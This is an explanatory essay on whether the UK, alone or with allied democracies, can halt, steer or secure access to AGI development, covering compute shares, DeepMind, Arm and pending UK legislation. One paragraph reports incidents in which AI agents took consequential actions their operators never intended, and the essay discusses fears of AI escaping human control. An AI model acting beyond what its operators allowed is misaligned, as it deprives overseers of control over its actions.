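# Whether the UK can control AGI development alone, and what control by allied democracies would require

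## What would it mean for a country to control AGI development?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. American and Chinese companies lead the attempt to build it, and during 2026 British politicians argued over whether a government should stop them, or at least change how they build it. Whether the United Kingdom could do either alone, or only with other democracies, depends a good deal on which of several things people mean by "control".

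"AGI" is also a loose term. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, but doesn't specify whose performance counts. The definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) include a system that does most jobs at least as well as a typical person and one that matches the best professionals at virtually everything, including learning new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term nebulous and proposes scoring models on the broad abilities that psychologists measure in people, such as reasoning and memory. The choice of definition matters to anyone drafting a law, because AI could do most jobs as well as a typical person long before it matches the best professionals.

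Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It might also set its own goals, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Most proposed bans target ASI, so a country could pass one and still leave AGI legal. These include the British and American bills described in September in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The UK government thinks a ban is the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

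### What it takes to build a frontier model

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models of the day. They first gather and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output). In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of the data, skilled labour and compute (the chips and the data centres that house them) for one leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

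Staying at the frontier costs far more than that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Only a small part of this compute goes into the final training run of any one model. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went on experiments. Researchers are also scarce. Mark Zuckerberg offered enormous pay packages to people he wanted for Meta's AI lab and, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), delivered soup to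 them by hand.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows five developers that stand out for how much compute they use: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. All are American-owned, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 range from 1.7 million chips for OpenAI to 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 (a common AI chip) and with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of these chips and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A government that shut down all five would therefore probably leave most of the world's AI chips with other users, who are using them for other work for now.

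The order by quality is slightly different. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the top five places on 27 October, followed by one from Google. All three companies have released newer models since.

China is the only other country with developers close behind. Epoch AI names six notable ones: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chinese models are still widely used. At one point in July 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers, all came from Chinese companies (Fortune, 2026). France, Canada and South Korea also have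 developers, but none with the resources of the American or Chinese leaders.

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Neither the developer nor a government can recall a model once it has been downloaded. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models by 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days. Whatever a state does to a frontier developer, a comparable model will be free to download within months, at least while frontier models keep improving and the followers keep publishing their weights.

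### Four kinds of control

The simplest kind of control is a domestic halt, in which the state stops AGI development on its own soil. A statute is weak evidence that a state can do this. Britain's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recounted in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Better evidence would be a legal limit that engineers can apply, officials who can find a large training run, and a developer that gave up such a run because of that enforcement. Finding the runs is already partly feasible. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to follow 86 data-centre sites, which hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

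Halting AGI development worldwide is a far larger task than halting it domestically. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asks Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition to prohibit it everywhere. To show that it controlled development worldwide, a state would need developers abroad to stop when it or its coalition required them to, and a way to verify that nobody had continued in secret. The absence of AGI would not prove control, because progress might have stalled for technical reasons.

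Steering means changing how companies develop AGI, how fast, or under what safeguards, without stopping the work. This is what the UK government wants. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: AI should do what people want, and they should be able to step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check on developers; and the technology should stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four stops anyone from building AGI. Steering can also be informal. A 2025 forum essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, describes a hypothetical in which a couple of officials visit each lab and ask, off the record, to follow its progress. They could fall back on export law if the lab refused. The test of steering is whether a developer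 delayed, altered or withheld a model that it would otherwise have released. If a company lets the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, examine a model and then launches it unchanged on the planned day, AISI has not steered the company, though it has learned something about the model.

Finally, a state may secure access to AI or a share of the income it generates. Contracts, shareholdings and domestic data centres are all evidence of this. The hard test is whether hospitals and ministries could keep their AI running if a foreign supplier or its government cut them off.

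### Why access passes for control

Governments pursue access to AI under the name "sovereign AI", a term that causes much of the confusion between access and steering. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests, which covers both. The paper advises middle powers (here, advanced economies other than the US and China that host no independent frontier developer) to specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, pool sovereignty with others, or hedge between suppliers. Each of these could improve a country's terms of access, but none would enable it to halt AGI development.

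In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain "must have greater control" over AI, by which she meant fewer dependencies and more resilience (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). The main instrument was a £500 million fund for British AI companies, which came with free time on public supercomputers and fast visas. At its launch, she said she wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). The fund was never meant to match Anthropic, and all of it would cover only about a week of the company's recent compute spending. But a policy of helping more companies build AI cannot also serve as a policy of stopping AI, and nothing in it obliges a lab in California to do anything differently.

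There is a reasonable argument that access can lead to the power to steer AI development. Kendall wants Britain to be a "keystone", a partner the others cannot do without, which would let it bargain. This may be right, but proving it would take a case where Britain threatened to withhold something and a developer changed course in response. In his RUSI commentary, Browne also uses the word "sovereignty", but for the opposite policy. He argues that true AI sovereignty means humanity stays in charge of AI, and that a ban is the way to achieve it.

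### Why some want control and others oppose a halt

Most of the late-2026 debate in Britain stems from a fear that people will lose control of AI itself, which is a separate issue from a state's control over companies. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The same day AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. Smaller failures have already happened. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took consequential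 actions over the summer that their operators never intended. These incidents show that developers cannot fully predict what their agents will do, but the argument that a future system would permanently escape human control still rests on extrapolation.

Misuse is already a concern with current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that several developers have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Burnham also suspected that AI tools were behind a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, though the investigation was still open. Another concern is the concentration of power. Kendall says five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% a year earlier. Countries without such companies worry about depending on them. "There is no such thing as happy vassalage,"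 President Macron of France said, as quoted by Chatham House.

These worries call for different remedies, which can conflict. An AI that escapes human control in California endangers Britain even if Britain has banned it, so the fear of losing control is a reason for a worldwide halt or for effective steering. Economic dependence is a reason to seek access, which usually means more AI development, and sooner.

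People can oppose a halt and still accept that the risks are real. Kendall called a pause a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because other nations would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. Her argument is strong if Britain stops alone but weak if every country stops, because no other nation would then be pulling ahead. Ministers from her party also cite AI's potential benefits for medicine, public services and growth. That objection applies even to a worldwide halt, which would delay those benefits and might lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

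Others doubt that a halt is needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats both a plateau and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as plausible, and a government that acts before the evidence is clear may impose useless or unnecessary rules. But the same uncertainty means that waiting may not be safe. Another objection is that state control could do more harm than it prevents. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* concedes that it might concentrate power in dangerous hands and turn a race between companies into a race between governments, though its author thinks fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances of disaster.

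### The two claims

The British government already accepts that the UK cannot manage AGI development alone. Narayan said so in October 2026, adding that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". Browne, who wants much more drastic action, agrees. But the claim is too broad, because any state that can pass and enforce laws could conceivably halt development within its borders, and access depends partly on money. The narrower claim to test is that the UK, acting alone, can neither halt AGI development worldwide nor steer it.

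The other claim is that allied democracies could do what Britain cannot. Some supporters want democracies to build the most powerful systems first, while others want them to stop anyone from building such systems. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research body, raises an objection that applies to both groups. It argues that if the risks are as large as the coalition's advocates believe, governance cannot stop at the coalition's border. The claim also depends heavily on who counts as an ally. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of global AI compute, so a coalition without it would start with at most about 25%, minus China's share.

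## How much of AGI development lies within the UK's reach?

Britain has data centres, two public AI supercomputers, the head offices of Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, and many AI researchers. Whether the government could withhold any of these from AGI development depends on where each one is located and who owns it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities of a country's firms from those that take place on its soil. Swiss firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, for example, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Neither kind of link is enough to give a government control. DeepMind has its head office in London, but its owner is in California and nearly all the chips it uses are presumably outside Britain.

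### Data centres and supercomputers

The UK has 602 data centres, more than any country except the United States (Illingworth, 2026, *The UK Has 602 Data Centres*). This count is a poor guide to AI capacity because it treats a building full of bank records the same as one with 100,000 AI chips. Computing capacity is a better measure. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (July 2025) put Britain's share at about 3% of the world's computing power, or 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity. The 3% covers all kinds of computing, and much of it is poorly suited to AI.

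Britain's share of AI compute must be less than 3%, and could well be half that or less. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, puts the share for all of Europe at roughly 5%. It projects that European AI capacity will reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026. Britain's 1.8 GW would make up almost all of that if it all served AI, but most of Europe's AI capacity today is in the Nordic countries.

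Estimates of the larger powers' shares of AI compute vary with the method and the unit. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which gave these shares on 27 October 2026. An older count of computing clusters, from May 2025, put China's share at 15%. But that kind of count is far from complete. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Europe 2031 gives China about 11% of AI compute measured by electricity but only around 5% measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips deliver less performance per watt.

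Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so some of the chips in Britain probably belong to American companies. The government could still send inspectors to a data centre in Slough, whoever owned the chips, but it could not send them to the same company's data centre in Texas.

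The machines that the state controls most fully are also the smallest part of the total. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gave the capacity of the government's AI Research Resource in July 2025 as 21 AI exaFLOPS, or 21 quintillion calculations per second, and planned to reach 420 exaFLOPS by 2030. The 2025 capacity equals about 5,300 Nvidia H100 chips, using the conversion in *UK public-sector AI compute* of 3,958 trillion low-precision calculations per second per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The public machines thus had about one three-thousandth of the world total, and OpenAI alone used some 300 times as much computing power as they provided. If ministers switched them off, the main losers would be British scientists and AISI, to which the roadmap guarantees dedicated time on the machines.

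### How much time would withholding the chips buy?

A short calculation shows what the upper bound of 3% is worth. Suppose the world's AI compute grows by a factor *g* each year and Britain removes a share *s* of it. The world is left with 1 − *s* of its former stock, and it recovers the old level after *t* years, when (1 − *s*) × *g*^*t* = 1. Solving for *t* gives the delay:

*t* = −ln(1 − *s*) / ln(*g*)

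Europe 2031 estimates current growth at about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, removing 3% would set the world back about 14 days, removing 5% (all of Europe's share) about 24 days, and removing 70% (roughly the American share) about 18 months.

Other estimates of growth change the result somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a figure, published on 18 November 2026, of 2.6-fold growth in world capacity in a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports average growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Both measure calculations, while Europe 2031 measures electricity, which grows more slowly because each generation of chips performs more calculations per watt. Europe 2031 also forecasts that growth will fall to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because the machines that print advanced chips are hard to build quickly. With slower growth, the same share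 would gain more time.

| Growth in AI compute per year | 3% removed | 5% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× (Emberson, average since 2022) | 9 days | 16 days | 12 months |
| 2.6× (Epoch AI, November 2026) | 12 days | 20 days | 15 months |
| 2.2× (Europe 2031, current) | 14 days | 24 days | 18 months |
| 1.25× (Europe 2031, forecast for 2031) | 50 days | 84 days | 5.4 years |

All of these figures are based on the assumption that progress towards AGI tracks the world's total compute. That probably overstates Britain's reach, since the leading developers use less than half of the total and much of Britain's capacity is unsuitable for AI. A developer that rented much of its compute in Britain would suffer more than average, and its rivals less.

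The calculation also assumes that nobody reroutes chips, which is harder to believe. By May 2026, chip production had begun to limit the growth of AI compute, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. When chips are scarce, someone else will buy any chip that Britain turns away. Europe 2031 likewise assumes in its forecast that more data centres in Europe would change Europe's share of compute but probably not the world total. To cause the full 14-day delay, Britain would therefore have to switch off or impound every AI chip already in the country. If new chips went elsewhere, the delay would shrink to about six days within a year, because the idle chips would be a smaller part of a larger stock.

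A British refusal to host data centres would hurt American developers if sites rather than chips were the bottleneck, but the sites they lost would be among their less attractive ones. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence call compute Britain's most tangible form of leverage and say that American developers are short of land, power and public tolerance for new data centres. But they also cite an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. The Tony Blair Institute found in 2025 that British industry paid four times as much for electricity as American industry, and thought the country unlikely to reach its target of 6 GW of AI-ready capacity by 2030. Coleman and Lawrence also want to trade sites for guaranteed access to frontier models, which would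 give the government a reason to keep the data centres running.

### The people at Google DeepMind

DeepMind is the British asset whose loss could matter most at the frontier. Google bought the company in 2014 for what Tech Policy Press called "the price of two Crossrail stations". AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 5* (2024) recounts that DeepMind remained an independent entity within Google for several years, then merged with Google Brain, another Google AI lab, in 2023. As a result, Britain now hosts the head office of an international lab rather than a separate company with a foreign owner.

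The compute formula gives a first, generous estimate of the delay from closing DeepMind. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly under half of that, so perhaps 12% of the world total. If all those chips stood idle, the delay would be about two months. But a British order wouldn't make them idle, because most of them are outside Britain. Even at the 3% upper bound, Britain's AI chips would amount to 480,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than xAI had at its two Memphis data centres at the end of 2025. Google had about 4 million in operation. It could give DeepMind's share to its American researchers or rent it to customers such as Anthropic.

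Google would lose people, and the formula doesn't count them. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute. The finding let every developer get more from the chips it already had.

A rough extension of the formula can include this kind of work. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods triple what a given chip can achieve each year, and that researchers in Britain contribute a tenth of that improvement. Progress runs at a rate of ln(2.2) + ln(3) with the British researchers and ln(2.2) + 0.9 × ln(3) without them, which is about 6% slower. The world would fall three weeks further behind each year, so the delay would exceed three months after five years. On these assumptions,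 Britain's researchers matter more than its chips, because losing them slows progress for as long as they are gone.

Even so, three weeks a year is probably too high. It would be right only if the researchers stopped work altogether and nobody elsewhere had the ideas they would have had. Useful methods don't seem to stay exclusive for long, given how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones. But one group may sometimes find something that others would miss for years, and an average doesn't reflect that.

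The effect of stopping DeepMind also depends on whether it is ahead. If DeepMind were about to build AGI and Britain could stop it, the delay would last until the runner-up caught up. With Anthropic and OpenAI both competing at the frontier in late 2026, that delay would probably be short. If DeepMind were behind, stopping it might not delay AGI at all.

### Arm, other labs and the wider workforce

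Arm, in Cambridge, designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought it in 2016 and still owns most of it. In AI data centres, Arm's designs are mainly used in the general-purpose processors that send work to AI chips from Nvidia, Google and others, which do the heavy arithmetic. These Arm-based processors are common. Many of the largest clusters listed by Epoch AI in 2025 were to use Nvidia's GB200, which joins an Arm-based processor to two Nvidia AI chips.

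If Britain stopped Arm from licensing its designs, the chips already in data centres would keep working. Customers also already hold designs, as well as contracts they could try to enforce abroad. Nvidia, for example, said it would keep a 20-year Arm licence when its attempt to buy the company collapsed in 2022. A company that lost access could switch to Intel or AMD processors, which many AI servers already use, though it would have to redesign hardware and rewrite some software. That might disrupt new servers for months, and could harm developers more than losing every data centre in Britain. But the disruption would happen only once, and customers would then have good reason to avoid depending on Arm again. The chokepoints hardest to work around are in chip manufacturing, outside Britain.

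The other labs' London offices are easier to replace. OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States there in 2023, and Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft also employ AI researchers there. If Britain closed these offices, the companies would lose staff who didn't want to move, but they would keep their main research sites and most of their chips. Closing only some of the offices would achieve even less, because researchers can change employers without leaving London. Jordan Hoffmann, first author on DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, was running a London lab for Microsoft by 2024.

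Britain also doesn't have an unusual concentration of researchers for its size. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Britain is stronger in checking AI systems. More than 12,500 people work in the AI assurance industry that has grown up around AISI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which counts this expertise among the country's sources of leverage. However, if British testers refused to examine new models, developers would lose some warnings about dangerous behaviour but could keep building, and perhaps release their models sooner.

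### Could the government take the companies over?

DeepMind and Arm are still UK-registered companies. A reader who pointed this out in a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, suggested that it leaves Britain "a few nuclear options to take them over". Parliament could certainly change who owns a British company, but it is less clear how much of DeepMind or Arm Britain would gain by taking the shares.

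The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is the main tool for controlling ownership. It lets ministers examine an acquisition and block it, undo it or attach conditions. Regulations under the Act listed 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, in which a buyer must notify the government before taking more than a quarter of a company. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of a Welsh chip factory it had taken over the year before. The Act also covers ideas and technical information. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

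But the Act applies only to transactions, and it doesn't cover those completed before 12 November 2020, which excludes Google's purchase of DeepMind and SoftBank's purchase of Arm. Ministers could step in if SoftBank sold its stake in Arm, or if DeepMind transferred rights in an important model to a new owner. They would have a weaker case against a transfer within Alphabet, Google's parent company, if its American businesses already had the right to use the model.

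The Act also can't bring back companies that Britain has already sold. More than half of Britain's fast-growing young companies end up with foreign buyers, according to Tech Policy Press. *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) found from freedom-of-information disclosures that even among companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund, more than a third are US-owned. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge calls this "the DeepMind pattern", in which British research needs a foreign buyer to reach the market and Britain keeps influence but loses control.

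The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict goods leaving the country and technology sent abroad electronically, whether or not anything is being sold, on grounds that include national security. Ministers could in principle require a licence before DeepMind's London staff sent model parameters or training code to California. A licence requirement would seriously disrupt a lab that works across the Atlantic every day. It would not cover code and models already in the United States, and the Act gives some protection to ordinary scientific communication. Google could respond by moving the sensitive work out of London.

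This power is much stronger in the country where the developer keeps its people and models, as the United States showed in June 2026. President Trump imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and British users lost access for three weeks, as Coleman and Lawrence recount. AISI and American users lost access too, because Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. A British minister has no comparable power over Anthropic, and only partial power over DeepMind.

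The remaining option is nationalisation, which Parliament can do by passing a new law. It can act quickly. In April 2025 it passed an Act in a single Saturday that let ministers direct British Steel to keep its Scunthorpe blast furnaces running. The owners of a nationalised company would normally be entitled to compensation, which for Arm would be enormous. Steel was also a much easier case, because a blast furnace can't be moved, and it keeps its value when the management changes.

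Nexperia is a closer parallel. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company's main decisions, fearing that its Chinese owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers around the world warned of shortages. The Dutch government controlled the head office but not the factories in China that the business needed, and it suspended its order in November.

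A British seizure of DeepMind would face the same difficulty. The government would get the UK company's offices, contracts and whatever intellectual property it held, but not Alphabet's chips in America. It might find copies of some models on machines in Britain, if Alphabet hadn't already cut off access, but Alphabet would keep its own copies and could go on developing them. Britain would then have a powerful model, at least until it went out of date, but would not have stopped anyone from developing AGI. Running the model for the whole country or training a successor would take far more compute than Britain's public supercomputers have. The US might also cut off Britain's access to other American models in response.

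DeepMind's staff would be its most valuable part, and buying the company wouldn't stop them from leaving. The government could offer better pay or appeal to those who share its aims, and some researchers might prefer to work on safety for a public body. Others could resign and join Anthropic's London office, unless Britain had closed that as well. An English court can enforce a reasonable clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor for some months, but California law makes most such clauses void, even those signed elsewhere.

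## What could UK law stop, at home and abroad?

Nationalising an AI company would be an extreme step, and governments more often pass laws that restrict what companies may build or sell. In autumn 2026, several proposals to regulate AI developers were before Parliament. The most drastic would ban work on superintelligence, but only in Britain. A government proposal would also cover developers in California and China, but with much lighter requirements.

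### The superintelligence bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill to ban superintelligent AI on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill and published it the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Stan calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while ControlAI, in its draft, and the law firm Pinsent Masons call it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Ten Minute Rule bills often consist of little more than a title at this stage, so ControlAI's draft is the best guide to what this one would do, though the wording may have changed since.

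ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a prohibited system as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids any argument about how intelligent a superintelligence has to be. But an engineer can't test whether a partly trained model could defeat the army, and a prosecutor who waited for proof would be too late to prevent the damage.

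The draft therefore also regulates "precursors" to superintelligence. One is compute. The Home Secretary could require suppliers of AI chips and data centres to keep a register of their customers, how much compute each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Others are skills that an AI can use without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for instance by filtering the training data. The draft also bans work on automating AI research, whether or not it leads to superintelligence.

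These rules would probably matter more than the ban itself. The draft makes it a crime to develop superintelligence recklessly as well as deliberately, and a court would presume a substantial risk if a developer's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had treated that risk less carefully than a reasonable expert would. New frontier models tend to be better at hacking than their predecessors, so the presumption could apply to most major releases. The ban on automating AI research is even stricter. AGI could by definition do AI research, so a company probably could not lawfully build it in Britain under this bill, even though the bill never mentions AGI.

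An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate the model's parameters, the code and the hardware, and would normally order their destruction. Inspectors could enter data centres and test systems. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop work for renewable periods of up to six months, even if it had broken no rule. With enough skilled inspectors, these penalties and powers would give Britain most of what it needs to halt development at home.

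The draft would do much less abroad. An offence occurs only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work takes place in the UK. That would probably cover a training run that Google DeepMind's staff designed and directed from London on chips in Iowa, though Google might avoid the law by moving the project's leaders to California. The draft expressly exempts work done wholly abroad. The Home Secretary could send an emergency order to OpenAI in San Francisco, but OpenAI would commit no offence by ignoring it if all the work took place there. The draft relies on diplomacy to stop development elsewhere. It would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year.

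More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking him to back the bill and to pursue an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Stan reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

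Without government support, the bill has little chance. As Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains, private members' bills very rarely become law, partly because Parliament gives them so little time. The Commons set the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November, but that did not guarantee a debate. Ten Minute Rule bills usually come behind others on a Friday, and if the House doesn't reach one, a single MP can block it by shouting "object". The bill had not become law by 18 November, when a Commons committee reported that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

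### Foreign developers and the cyber bill

The government's own proposal is part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025 to protect services such as energy, water, transport and health from cyberattacks. The bill applies to companies that provide relevant services in the UK even if they have no base there, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. This is extraterritorial reach, a state's legal claim to regulate companies or conduct outside its borders. The claim depends on a connection to Britain, in this case the service the company provides there.

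On 12 October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services against new threats from AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government tabled an AI clause a week later. Smith (2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*) writes that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. It would also let the government require developers to test their own models, and let ministers impose sanctions on those that didn't comply. Smith argues that a developer anywhere in the world could come under these powers as a "critical supplier" if, say, a British energy company used its model.

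It is less clear how many developers this would affect. The bill lets each sector's regulators designate critical suppliers, as Conservative MP Ben Spencer explained in Parallel Parliament's transcript of the bill's third committee sitting (2026). In the version introduced in 2025, a regulator could designate a company only if it supplied an essential service directly and if an incident affecting its systems could cause disruption that significantly affects the economy or society. A company whose model helps balance the electricity grid might meet that test, but one whose model drafts an energy company's emails presumably would not.

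Smith thinks the clause could also reach the developers of open-weight models. This looks harder, because a company that downloads such a model and runs it on its own machines may have no contract with the developer. Ministers could tell the energy company to stop using the model, but a Chinese developer that had never sold the company anything would have little reason to respond to a British regulator. The government planned to settle the details later, through secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

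Ministers had already asked for a blunter power in August. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that amendments to the bill would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier, or to disable or remove anything that supplier had already installed. The government adapted the power from those it used to restrict Huawei equipment in 5G networks. A minister could potentially use it to order hospitals and power stations across the country to remove a foreign AI model.

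The minister could do this without publicly naming the supplier or sending it a copy of the order. Secrecy may help against a hostile supplier, but it would make the power less useful for steering a developer, which can't change its behaviour to comply with an order it doesn't know about. The developer might guess the reason when its customers left, but ministers who wanted a safer model would do better to tell the developer what was wrong with the current one.

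The fines could be large. In the 2025 version, a company could be fined £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for a serious breach, and up to 10% for defying a national security direction. The secondary legislation will determine much of what an AI developer would have to do to avoid a fine.

*Alex Sobel's amendment* to the same bill would have allowed ministers to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers asked for a similar "kill switch" in September. This power might help if a dangerous system were running in Slough, but it would not stop a copy in Virginia. Shutting down a whole data centre could also cut off banks and hospitals unconnected to the emergency, so ministers would want to be able to switch off the AI system alone.

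The Commons passed the cyber bill on 16 June, and a Lords committee debated it on 1 and 3 September, according to the UK Parliament's page for the bill. Smith expected a debate on the AI clause on 26 October. Even if the clause becomes law in the form she describes, it will not control training. Britain could learn how a foreign model behaves and keep it out of the electricity grid, but the developer could still train its next model.

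### The missing power to halt

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought Britain needed much more law. Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. Five concern information. The government has no statutory power to access models and no system for independently verifying developers' safety claims. Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, or report serious incidents afterwards, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Two more gaps concern responsibility. The law doesn't define which harms and risks are acceptable, and it offers inadequate redress to people harmed by AI.

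The other three are about stopping AI development or deployment. Ministers lack the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Controls on training and on developers' internal use of models before release are insufficient, as are safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models.

The lack of a power to halt deployment is the most important gap for control. AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee points out that this doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if AISI and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. If AISI found that a model helps novices make a biological weapon, the company could still lawfully release it. A power to halt deployment would let a minister keep that model off the British market.

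But the power would cover only deployment, and most of the work towards AGI happens before that. A developer might use its strongest model for months to help its own researchers without selling it to anyone in Britain, so a minister would have no sale to block. A law covering training and internal use would help with a lab in London, but the committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

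Some UK law applies to foreign companies. Data protection law, for example, already covers American companies that offer services to people in Britain, and the cyber bill would add to their duties. But Britain can't control development work abroad if the company is willing to give up its British business.

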